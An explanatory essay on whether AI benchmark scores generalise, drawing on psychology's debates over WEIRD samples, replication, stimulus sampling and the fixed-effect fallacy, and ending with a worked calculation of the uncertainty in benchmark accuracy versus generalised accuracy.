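# Do AI benchmark results generalise? What psychology's external-validity debate predicts

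## Samples, conclusions and benchmarks

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, materials, settings or times other than those in the original study. Psychologists have worried about it since at least the 1940s, because they so often recruit whoever is available, usually students, and then draw conclusions about people in general. Artificial intelligence (AI) benchmarks now raise a similar worry. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers test a model on it, and readers take the score as a measure of what the model can do.

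A researcher might observe that students at one university did X and conclude that people do X. Similarly, a benchmark user might see that a model answered 90% of the questions correctly and conclude that it is competent in the subject. Both inferences go from examined cases to a much larger, unexamined set called the target population, which is all the cases that the conclusion should cover. The conclusion about people leaves the target population vague, since "people" could mean every human being or only adults in rich countries. The conclusion about the model is even vaguer, since its target population might be every question that a textbook on the subject could contain, every question that users will ask, or all the work that a competent person does.

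A score can also mislead if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability or trait its makers say it measures. An arithmetic test in very small print, for example, may actually measure eyesight. Its results could generalise well to other pupils and other days, but a teacher would still learn little from them about the pupils' arithmetic.

### Who takes part in psychology experiments

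In 1946 one researcher complained that the science of human behaviour was largely a science of college sophomores. According to Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, the share of studies in one leading social psychology journal that used college students rose from 20% in 1949 to 49% in 1959. By 1979 the share was 70% across four leading journals. Psychologists joked about this for decades, but they had little hard evidence that results from students misrepresented everyone else.

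Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan set out to supply that evidence in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010). They coined the acronym WEIRD for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that provide most of psychology's participants. They used figures from the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who had counted samples in the top journals of six subfields from 2003 to 2007. Of the participants, 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculated that an American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

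Henrich and colleagues say a researcher could reasonably generalise from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that the behaviour varies little between populations, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. They reviewed the comparative studies and found that WEIRD participants were at one end of that range on many tasks.

In the ultimatum game, for example, one player receives a sum of real money and offers part of it to a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Players in industrialised countries, mostly undergraduates, typically offer 40% to 50% and often reject offers below about 30%, even though a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. By the mid-1990s, researchers were citing such results as evidence of evolved, universal motives.

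Two later projects ran this game and related ones in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and nobody refused them. In about half of the societies, some players refused offers that were too generous, which American students almost never do. In the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, American adults gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia.

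By then the narrow sample had shaped theory. In 2000, Nowak and colleagues built an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game that matched the student results only after they added information about players' reputations. They concluded that humans had evolved to be fair in a world where reputation mattered. Henrich and colleagues point out that Tsimane theorists with only Tsimane data would have stopped at the simpler model because it fit their results.

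What the game measures is open to dispute. In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) suggested that the differences may come from how players interpret the situation rather than from deep psychological differences. The American figures fail to predict offers in a Hadza camp under either explanation, but if Baumard and Sperber are right, the different offers may not mean that the Hadza care less about fairness. This is a problem of construct validity, which more participants would not fix.

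The Müller-Lyer illusion, the other famous example, has fared worse. In it, two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. In a study published in 1966, Marshall Segall and colleagues showed it to 16 groups around the world. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while the effect on San foragers of the Kalahari was indistinguishable from zero. Henrich and colleagues featured this result prominently because if even basic vision varies between groups, almost anything might.

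Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. Nine children in northern India, blind from birth with cataracts, all saw it soon after surgery gave them sight. Henrich and colleagues have objected to the tiny sample and the crude measure. More relevant here, Amir and Firestone also re-examined the cross-cultural data. Segall's team had worked through interpreters and discarded more than half of the participants in some groups. When everyone was included, the Zulu group's results were closer to those of the Western groups. A 1905 study had even found a stronger illusion among forest-dwelling groups in southern India than among the English.

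The contrast between a fifth and zero is now weak evidence, though the wider question remains open. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, a reply to Amir and Firestone, reports large differences on other illusions between city dwellers in Britain and America, residents of a Namibian town and people in rural Namibian villages. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports that Michael Frank and colleagues found no strong difference between American and Chinese participants on an illusion of size, but that the Chinese participants said more about the background when describing pictures. Frank thinks differences tended to appear in tasks that drew on language and slow, effortful reasoning.

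### What the acronym was for

Henrich and colleagues thought many of the differences between populations were probably cultural, but allowed that others might come from the environment or from genes. They also expected the full list of similarities to be long, and gave examples that recur across very different societies, such as the recognition of basic facial expressions and a rough sense of quantity. But they argued that a researcher with only WEIRD data cannot tell which findings belong on that list.

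Henrich later told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that the acronym was "a kind of consciousness-raising device". It is not a scientific category, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats its inventors' warnings about it. Researchers should not divide the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, any more than a zoologist would sort animals into penguins and non-penguins. Nor should they assume a single scale from one to the other or look for a theory in the five letters. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, nevertheless scored its sites letter by letter, and *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* finds no theoretical justification for doing so.

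It has had limited success as a reminder. *Global minds and local contexts* (Jia, 2026) reports that a follow-up a decade after Arnett's count put the American share of samples in his six journals at 67%. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) says the same follow-up found a fall of about 10%, with other English-speaking and Western European countries making up the difference.

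Petrutiu and colleagues also did their own count of 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023. Only 18.9% of the samples consisted entirely of students, partly because so many researchers now recruit through online platforms. But 67.6% were Western, while Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7%. The articles gave no country for another 13.1%, so readers cannot judge how widely those results apply.

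### Four questions inside the "replication crisis"

Soon after the WEIRD paper appeared, psychologists found that many published results did not recur when the studies were repeated. In the best-known project, from 2015, researchers repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97 had reported statistically significant results, while 36 of the repeats found a significant effect in the same direction. Later projects, including SCORE, have repeated more studies. The phrase "replication crisis" covers all of this, but it groups together four questions that need different evidence.

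| Term | What stays the same | What changes | Equivalent for a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Data and analysis | Nothing | Run the marking script again on the model's saved answers |
| Robustness | Data | Analysis | Mark the saved answers by another defensible rule |
| Replicability | Procedure and analysis | Data | Put the same questions to the same model again |
| Generalisability | The claim | People, materials or settings | Try new questions, other wording or other users |

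The definitions of the first three terms follow *Replication*, a chapter of the textbook *Experimentology*, which sets them out in a grid of old or new data against old or new analysis. The fourth cell is empty because it has no agreed name. Generalisability requires more than any cell in the grid. A study could have differed in many ways, such as its people, questions, wording or date. Each of these dimensions is called a facet, and a result may hold when one facet changes but fail when another does.

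Robustness is perhaps the least familiar of the four. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the original data. The project could show how far a finding depends on the analyst's choices, but not whether the finding holds in another country, because it recruited no new participants.

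Psychologists usually use "replication" for studies with new data and "reproduction" for reanalyses of existing data, whereas researchers in computational science and economics may do the reverse, according to FORRT's *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*. Schmalz (2025) notes that the 2015 project had "reproducibility" in its title although it estimated replicability. Anyone who moves between psychology and AI therefore needs to check what a claim of "replication" involved, because it may mean only that someone ran the same code twice.

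These distinctions also matter when a replication fails. If a study works in Michigan and fails in Manila, the original result may have been a fluke, or the effect may be real in Michigan and absent in Manila. Most psychologists blamed the replication crisis on poor statistics and loose experimental practice. The Transmitter's *Psychology research skews mostly white and wealthy* recounts that some thought narrow samples were part of the cause, because researchers were trying to repeat findings in populations where they had never held. A successful replication with a second group of American undergraduates makes the finding more secure for American undergraduates, but it is little evidence that the finding holds for anyone else.

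Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs think it is short-sighted to leave generalisability until psychology's other problems are solved, because the field's narrow assumptions and methods helped to cause its replication failures. The case for waiting is that there seems little point in running a study in twenty countries if one laboratory cannot get the same result twice from its own students. Evidence on sampling alone cannot support an argument as broad as theirs, but researchers who wait for perfect replicability may never examine whom their results describe.

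### From marked answers to a headline

The entry on AI model evaluation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a small example with most of the parts of a real benchmark. A researcher wants to know whether a model can do maths. She cannot observe that ability directly, so she chooses a task that draws on it, multiplying three-digit whole numbers, and writes 1,000 strings of the form "Calculate X * Y =". Each string is an item, meaning one question or task in a benchmark, and has a reference answer, here the correct product.

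She also needs a scoring rule. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's output matches the reference answer. Mean error is the average distance between the output and the reference answer. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 products right, but the first misses the other 100 by 1 and the second misses them by 500,000. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but their mean errors are 0.1 and 50,000. For a user who needs a rough estimate, the first model is excellent and the second is useless, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

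The researcher also chooses the test conditions, including how to word the prompt, whether the model answers freely or picks from a list, and whether it can use a calculator. Most modern tests of this kind involve a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around the model. These choices can lead to very different conclusions about the same model. The researcher usually reports an average over all the items under one set of conditions.

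There are 900 three-digit numbers and so 810,000 ordered pairs. If she drew her 1,000 pairs at random, and the model had not been trained on them, her 90% score is good evidence about the other 809,000. It is much weaker evidence about external validity, meaning whether the result extends to tasks such as multiplying five-digit numbers or solving word problems in Swahili. Whether multiplication shows that a model "can do maths" at all is a question of construct validity. A model can succeed through a shortcut that has little to do with the ability being tested, and it can fail because of an incidental demand of the task, such as the answer format.

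The proviso about not having seen the items matters because a benchmark can measure memory instead of skill when its items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. This is called contamination. Outsiders often cannot check for it because developers train on enormous collections of text that are frequently private.

Older benchmarks made the target population a little clearer. Developers usually trained a model on one part of a dataset and tested it on another part with the same statistical make-up, so a score was at least a claim about more data of that kind. Most datasets for today's models consist of only a test set. These models can attempt any task that can be put into words, and the tests have moved towards expert knowledge and broad abilities such as reasoning by analogy. The claims based on them have also become broader. Some researchers, including Raji and colleagues,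 are sceptical of benchmarking as a whole.

Benchmark results lose detail as they are reported. Developers average a thousand marks into one score and put it in a table under the benchmark's name, which usually refers to a subject or an ability and seldom to the items. An announcement repeats the score and the name, and a journalist then writes that the model is good at maths. The news report leaves out the scoring rule, the prompt and the scaffold. In some cases these were never public, because companies frequently test models on private datasets without disclosing how they designed the tests.

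Henrich and colleagues described much the same habit in psychology. They wrote that a typical article describes a decision bias or a psychological process, gives little information about the participants beyond age and gender, and leaves readers to assume that the finding applies to humans in general. Arnett remarked that psychologists would bristle if a leading journal had to call itself the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology of American Undergraduate Psychology Students*. The maths benchmark's name similarly omits that the test consists of one thousand three-digit products, typed in English and marked by exact match.

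## What is being sampled when a model is tested

The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach devised a scheme for keeping track of the details of an experiment, and it also suits the details that a benchmark's name leaves out. Every experiment has units (usually people), treatments the units receive, observations the researcher makes, and a setting. Cronbach wrote "utos" for the particular units, treatments, observations and setting in a study, and "UTOS" for the whole domain the researcher is asking about. He added an asterisk to the capitals for units, treatments, observations and settings that nobody in the study had directly examined.

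Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, built on this scheme. They often write "outcomes" for observations, and they sometimes count time separately because it can vary independently of the other four features. One of their examples is a 1976 experiment in which nurses at a single Montreal hospital gave patients awaiting abdominal or chest surgery a short course on surgery, including a tour of the building. The researchers measured recovery in ten ways, including by counting painkillers. They probably wanted to know whether educating surgical patients helps them recover in hospitals generally, and each term in that question covers far more than the experiment did.

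| Facet | In the Montreal experiment | In an AI test | A change that might alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Patients at one hospital | The model and its scaffold | Another model, or the same one with other tools |
| Treatments | The nurses' course | The items and the wording of the prompt | New questions on the same subject |
| Outcomes | Ten measures of recovery | The scoring rule, or whoever does the marking | Another defensible way of marking |
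| Settings | A hospital in Montreal | The users and the workplace, real or simulated | Novices in place of experts |
| Time | The 1970s | The model version and the test date | An unannounced update |

Benchmark questions fit the scheme awkwardly because each one is both something the model receives, like the nurses' course, and part of the measuring instrument, like the painkiller count.

Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, add mechanisms, the processes through which a treatment produces its outcome, to the list. They also warn that facets can interact. A survey result from 2000 might hold in the same survey in a later year, and in another survey from 2000 that measures the outcome differently, yet fail when both the year and the measure change. Likewise, an evaluator who tests new wording and a new scaffold separately has not checked whether the result holds when both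 change.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how narrow its test was on every facet. It compares ways of marking AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) on a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agents ran on two models from one family, the tasks came from two domains, a model from the same family played the customer, and the judge models all came from one vendor. The paper warns that figures such as its rate of disagreement between markers may not hold elsewhere. It predicts that one finding will hold, which is that a widely used marking method can miss a serious type of failure. A narrow sample is enough to support that finding, because one clear case shows that the method can miss such a failure.

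### Questions in place of participants

Developers usually test a model to learn about that model. They therefore don't need to generalise from a sample of subjects, as a psychologist does when testing 200 students to learn about people outside the study.

The critique of WEIRD samples therefore applies much better to the choice of items in most benchmarks than to the choice of model, where it has little force. A few thousand questions, perhaps all in English and taken from exams, stand in for everything people might ask, much as American undergraduates stood in for humanity.

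Psychologists have paid less attention to how they sample stimuli and tasks than to how they sample people. In the middle of the last century, Egon Brunswik accused them of a "double standard". *Keep it real* recounts his objection that they sampled people in order to generalise but mostly did not do the same with stimuli and tasks. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes his remedy, representative design, in which researchers first name the situations they hope to cover and then sample those situations as well as the people. Representative design is still rare. Shadish and colleagues note that classical test theory assumes a test's items are a random sample of all possible items, but that few researchers draw items that way. AI evaluators therefore face the part of the sampling problem that psychologists have worked on least.

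Even a claim about one model can be broader than it seems, because a product name may cover several versions and a score for one may not hold for later ones. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that GPT-4 in March may differ substantially from GPT-4 in September, even in its responses to identical prompts.

The critique of participants does apply when the claim is about "language models" in general, because anyone who tests a few models and draws such a conclusion is sampling subjects. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models keep track of where information came from, treats its six models as a fixed set in the main analysis and as a sample from a wider population in a second. The main result, an effect of conversation memory on one kind of error, held in the second analysis. Differences between models accounted for about 36% of the variation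 that the other factors left unexplained, though six models are too few to estimate that share precisely.

Running one model many times does not solve this problem. Lin warns against analysing 1,000 outputs from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants, since the outputs all come from the same network and training. In one project, simulated participants reproduced human behaviour in the ultimatum game but not the wisdom of crowds, where the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most individual guesses. That effect depends on people making independent errors, but the simulated participants behaved like a single body of knowledge.

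Randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI sample people, and the AI is the treatment. Psychology's old critique of its samples therefore applies directly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists heavy reliance on WEIRD samples among the threats to such trials, and warns that results from participants who know AI tools well may not hold for people with less experience.

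### The argument from analogy

Someone who expects benchmark results to generalise badly because psychology's results did is arguing from analogy. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Psychologists drew conclusions about broad populations from narrow samples that they had not chosen at random.
2. Many of those conclusions were wrong, or held only for some groups.
3. Readers of benchmark scores draw conclusions about broad populations of tasks from narrow sets of items that nobody chose at random.
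4. Whatever made the psychologists' conclusions fail is also at work in AI testing.

The conclusion is that many claims based on benchmark scores will fail beyond the benchmark.

The historical premises are mostly sound. Results from the ultimatum game support them, although the Müller-Lyer contrast is now weak evidence. Psychology's record gives good reason to expect that some generalisations will fail, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that can be applied to AI.

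Benchmark readers make the same kind of inference when they take the randomly drawn three-digit products as evidence about "maths", but not when they take them as evidence about other such products. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, found that machine-learning researchers rarely specify the population behind a benchmark well enough for anyone to draw a second sample from it.

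The argument depends mostly on the premise that the same causes are at work, which is the weakest of the four. A narrow sample is a problem only if the result varies along the facet on which the sample is narrow. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) similarly traces most worries about external validity to the possibility that a treatment's effect differs between people or places. Shadish and colleagues observe that scientists almost never use random sampling when they generalise. They rely instead on similarity, on ruling out differences that do not matter and on explanations of why an effect occurs, and this often works.

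Ultimatum-game offers probably differ between societies because people grow up with different norms. No similar cause explains why a model would pass one algebra question and fail the next, so psychology's failures to generalise are not evidence that benchmark scores change with the questions. Only tests on new questions can provide that evidence. The analogy does provide a list of facets to vary and a reason to vary them.

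AI testing also differs from psychology in that developers can train a model towards a test, whereas nobody coached American undergraduates in how to divide money with strangers before an experiment. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite a range of evidence that developers increasingly tune the training data of newer models to reflect benchmark tasks. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, compare this to "teaching to the test" in schools. This makes the problem worse for AI than for psychology, and the direction of the error is predictable. A student sample might over- or underestimate how generous people are, but training towards a benchmark raises the score above what the model would achieve on similar questions its developers had not prepared for.

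Retesting a model is quick and cheap. A psychologist who wants to know whether a finding holds in twenty countries may need years and a large grant, while an evaluator can put thousands of new questions to a model in an afternoon. AI evaluators can therefore test directly many disputes about generalisation that psychologists could only argue over. Lin warns that researchers can also try dozens of prompts and settings and report only the combination that gave the result they wanted. The savings apply only to changes an evaluator can make at a keyboard, and trials with real users in real workplaces still take about as much time and money as they always did.

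Psychology experiments also usually estimate effects, while benchmarks usually report levels. Shadish and colleagues define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to them without it. A benchmark score of 90% involves no such comparison, and it will drop if the next set of questions is harder. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B 80%, and on a harder set they score 75% and 65%. Both scores have fallen by 15 points, but A still leads by ten.

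Real comparisons between models may or may not generalise this well. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, training methods that improve results on several benchmarks tend to improve them on new tasks as well. Hullman and colleagues are less optimistic and cite comparisons in which results on one benchmark rarely carried over to another. These claims can both be true, since an improvement that appears on several benchmarks has already been shown to generalise to some extent, unlike a lead on one benchmark. The contrast with psychology is also incomplete, because the average offer in the ultimatum game is a level, and it varied widely between societies.

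Finally, successive models are much less independent of each other than human participants are, because they share data and methods. This helps with some predictions, since it is reasonable to guess that a model's successor will share its weaknesses. But six similarly built models provide less evidence than six independent ones. This overlap also makes causes hard to identify. König and colleagues give the example of newer model families that need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better designs could explain this, but the training data changed over the same years, and few developers document their training runs well enough for outsiders to separate the two effects.

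### Habits that the two fields share

Hullman and colleagues drew on hundreds of papers to compare experimental social psychology with supervised machine learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to label new ones. They found that researchers in both fields make choices after seeing the results. A psychologist may drop outliers or switch measures until a result is statistically significant. A machine-learning researcher may filter the data, or tune a new system more carefully than the systems it is compared with, until the new system beats the best published score. These choices can inflate the published result even when the researcher isn't knowingly cheating.

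Machine-learning researchers, like psychologists, tend to describe their results too broadly. Some write that a system has learned "reading comprehension" when it may have answered the questions without using the passage.

Hullman and colleagues' most serious charge is that many claims in both fields cannot be refuted. A psychologist who predicts only that two things are related can count almost any association as support, and a critic would have to prove that the relationship is exactly zero. In machine learning, a paper typically reports that a new method reached a certain accuracy on a certain dataset. New data cannot contradict that report, because the report concerns only the old data. Readers take a broader claim from it, which is hard to test unless someone has said which population the dataset represents. Researchers have occasionally collected a fresh sample from the population they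 thought a benchmark represented, and found that the original claims no longer held.

Social psychologists often look for small effects with small samples and noisy measures, so the effects that reach significance tend to be exaggerated. Machine-learning researchers have enormous datasets and worry more about systematic errors, such as a label that is less accurate for some social groups than for others. They are also prone to believe that with enough data they needn't ask how it arose. Psychologists want to explain behaviour, so they need an equation that resembles the process behind it, while engineers may only need accurate predictions.

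Hullman and colleagues think machine learning's problems may be easier to fix than psychology's, because once someone exposes a weakness, others devise a method that overcomes it. But developers can train models specifically to overcome a published weakness, and the fix may not extend beyond the examples that exposed it.

Their comparison dates from 2022 and mostly concerns systems that learned one task from one dataset. The complaint about undefined populations is stronger for today's general-purpose models, which usually have no training set that matches the test. The "worst of both worlds" in the title is a future in which each field borrows the other's methods without learning their limits, and researchers assume a study is rigorous because "now we do statistical testing".

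### External, construct and ecological validity

Shadish and colleagues describe construct validity as being about representation and external validity as being about extrapolation. For example, a researcher who calls the Montreal nurses' course "patient education" is claiming that the course represents that category, and is extrapolating if they also expect it to work in Toronto.

The boundary between external and construct validity is harder to find in an example from Salaudeen and colleagues, in which a model does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They class the claim that it can therefore answer linear algebra questions from a textbook as external validity, because giving the model those questions would test the claim directly. The claim that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs construct validity, because no single set of questions amounts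 to reasoning.

But they also note that the textbook claim might rest on an unstated middle step, that the olympiad score shows mathematical reasoning, which in turn produces good textbook answers. In practice it probably does, because the olympiad is for school pupils and its problems seldom call for linear algebra, so a reader who expects success on the textbook must be assuming some general ability. Testing the prediction is then a question of external validity, but inferring it from the olympiad score without a test also raises a question of construct validity.

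Giving human tests to models raises a similar difficulty because, as Lin puts it, changing the respondent changes what the score could mean. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) follows earlier work in distinguishing two senses of external validity. The first is whether results predict a model's behaviour in other situations. The second is whether an existing test remains valid when the subject is an AI system, which is largely a question of construct validity.

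Ecological validity is the most confusing of the three terms. Brunswik coined it for the correlation between a cue and what the cue indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of one person guessing another's age, where the ecological validity of a cue such as grey hair is its correlation with actual age. Most psychologists now use the term for how closely a study resembles everyday life, and Holleman and colleagues complain that these psychologists seldom say what they mean by it or how they judged it. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) makes a more usable distinction, in which external validity concerns whether a result holds for different individuals, and ecological validity concerns whether an effect found in an experiment matches the real-world effect for the same individuals. If external validity covers settings as well as people, ecological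 validity in this sense is one part of it.

Resemblance to everyday life is a poor guide to whether a result will generalise. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner gave the example of studying small children in a laboratory, an odd place that tends to make them anxious and less socially competent. That is a serious flaw in a study of how children behave at home, but the laboratory's strangeness makes it well suited to studying how they respond to a strange situation. Similarly, a multiple-choice test without tools looks nothing like office work, but it may be a good basis for predicting how a model will do on other tests of that kind. Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to stop asking for more "real-world" experiments and to name the context they care about.

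### Carrying a result to another population

The context an evaluator names may be one that the benchmark never sampled. Findley and colleagues distinguish generalisability, which concerns the population the sample came from, from transportability, which concerns a different population. Using a model's accuracy on 1,000 random three-digit products to estimate its accuracy on all the others is generalisation, and testing more products makes the estimate more precise. Using the same results to predict its accuracy on word problems in Swahili is transport. Testing more products would not help with that, because the evaluator still wouldn't know how the two populations differ.

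Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a move is legitimate. In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can take the effects from Los Angeles and reweight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

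Effect in New York = Σ (effect in Los Angeles at age z) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

The sign Σ means that they add up the results for every age z.

The same arithmetic works for a benchmark score. Suppose a model answers 95% of algebra questions and 60% of geometry questions correctly, and the benchmark is 80% algebra and 20% geometry. Its score is 88%. If a school's pupils ask 30% algebra and 70% geometry questions, the model's expected score there is 70.5%. The scores differ only because the mix of questions does. A reader could calculate the school's figure if the developer published scores by topic.

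The sum is reliable only if the assumption behind it holds. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers don't know anyone's age, so they group people by language skill, which is correlated with age but does not affect how well the treatment works. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the treatment has the same effect in both, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, some adjustment may be necessary. The data on skill look the same in either case, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ. Grouping benchmark questions by topic could mislead in the same way. If a model does well on algebra mainly because its training data contained many similar questions, then "algebra" is a stand-in for familiarity, and the model's 95% may not hold for pupils whose algebra questions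 are unlike those in the training data.

Some AI researchers have begun to build corrections of this type. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) develops one for evaluations in which the mix of cases differs from the target population and the available human ratings are a biased selection. The method supplements these ratings with imperfect ones from a model that imitates a human rater.

Researchers more often mention the problem without addressing it. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65% referred to external validity in some way, but very few had a section on it. Pearl and Bareinboim attribute this to incentives. Researchers look prudent when they list threats to a result but invite criticism when they state the assumption that would justify extending it, so they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".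 The school would have to assume that, within algebra and within geometry, its pupils' questions are on average as hard for the model as the benchmark's. A teacher could check that with a few dozen questions from class.

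## Benchmark questions as a sample from a larger set

A few dozen questions from class would give the teacher an estimate, and a different few dozen would give a slightly different one. Psychologists who study language have the same problem with words, and since the 1960s some have tried to account for it in their statistics.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs. She shows 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 people and times their reading. By chance, several of her nouns are short and common, so nearly everyone reads the nouns faster and the difference is statistically significant. She will find the same difference if she shows these words to 50 new people, but it may disappear if she picks new words.

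Her analysis treated the 50 readers as a sample from a larger population (a random factor), but the 40 words as if they were the only nouns and verbs in English (a fixed factor). In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". More generally, the fixed-effect fallacy is treating sampled materials as if they were the whole population, and so understating uncertainty. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, point out that language materials are nearly always a sample, because people can combine words into far more sentences than any experiment could use.

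Clark's remedy was to run the analysis twice. Each analysis produces a statistic called F, which compares the size of a difference with the background variation. F1 uses the variation between participants and F2 the variation between words. The researcher then combines them:

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

If F1 is 12 and F2 is 3, the combined figure is 2.4. In an experiment of this size, a value of about 4 usually counts as significant, so the researcher would have reported a significant effect if she had used F1 alone, but not if she had used the combined figure.

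Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* used simulated experiments to measure how often each test detected a difference that did not exist. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone gave these false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, so a test with an intended rate of 5% would give them at least half the time. But Clark's combined test was too cautious when the words varied little, so it would miss some real differences.

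Researchers can now account for both kinds of variation in one mixed-effects model, which combines fixed effects, such as the difference between nouns and verbs, with random effects, such as differences among individual readers and words. In an invented example from Baayen and colleagues, a participant responds to a word in 466 milliseconds. The model splits this into an average of 522, minus 28 because people respond quickly to this word, minus 26 because this participant is fast, and minus 2 that remains unexplained. After estimating how much words vary, researchers can calculate how much the average might change with new words.

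Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, complained that social psychologists seldom allowed for the sampling of stimuli, despite numerous warnings. Tests of implicit attitudes, for example, use photographs of particular African American and White people to represent two whole categories. If one set of faces happens to look friendlier, that will affect every participant. Traditional methods made it awkward to treat both participants and stimuli as samples, but mixed models can do this. Wolsiefer notes that researchers who ignore the variation between stimuli can still generalise to new participants, but only if those participants see the same stimuli.

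### One video, thousands of witnesses

In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended the complaint from stimuli to everything else a study holds constant, such as its instructions and setting. One of his main examples is verbal overshadowing, the idea that describing a face makes it harder to recognise later. In the original experiments, published in 1990, participants watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were worse at picking the robber out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task.

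In 2014, more than 30 laboratories jointly reported a repeat of the experiment with over 2,000 participants. When people wrote their descriptions just before seeing the line-up, the share who identified the robber fell by about 16 percentage points. Few findings in psychology have been replicated on this scale. But every participant had watched the same video of one robber.

The result is therefore secure for that video, but it comes from a sample of one face, and this robber's face may have been unusually hard to put into words. A single video can't be used to estimate how much the effect varies between videos, so Yarkoni tried a range of assumptions. As the assumed variation grew, the interval around the effect widened until it included zero. Another hundred laboratories using the same video would have narrowed the interval only slightly.

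Yarkoni favours a "slow" approach, in which researchers assume that a result holds only in situations very similar to the original until they have evidence that it extends further. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, argues in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences* that even this can be too generous, because a pattern in a sample may not hold even in the situation where researchers observed it. Daniël Lakens and colleagues criticise Yarkoni's proposal in *There is no generalizability crisis*, arguing that nobody can define the full range of procedures that might represent a psychological concept, so the statistics have no population to describe. This objection is strong when the concept is as loose as "memory for faces", but weaker when researchers can say what they would have sampled, such as other videos of robberies.

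### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

An evaluator who repeatedly tests a model on the same 200 questions is in much the same position as those laboratories. Each extra run makes the model's score on those questions more certain, but gives no evidence about how it would do on others.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities an evaluator might want to know. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the exact items in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its expected score on the wider set of similar items that the benchmark is treated as a sample of. Estimates of the two are usually close, but their uncertainties can differ greatly.

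Suppose a model answers 200 questions five times each and gets 80% of the answers right. It nearly always succeeds on some questions and nearly always fails on others. Its success rate has a variance of 0.12 between questions, and its marks on the same question have an average variance of 0.04 between runs. These add up to 0.16, the total variance of any set of right-or-wrong marks that is 80% right (0.8 × 0.2).

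For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed. The only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency, which averages out over 1,000 answers:

Standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(0.04 / 1,000) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 points

For generalised accuracy the evaluator might have drawn different questions. She has to add the variation between questions, which averages out over only 200:

Standard error of generalised accuracy = √(0.12 / 200 + 0.04 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

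The 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is roughly 79% to 81% for benchmark accuracy but 75% to 85% for generalised accuracy. Thousands more runs would shrink the first interval almost to nothing but leave the second nearly as wide. The evaluator would need about 800 questions to halve the width of the second.

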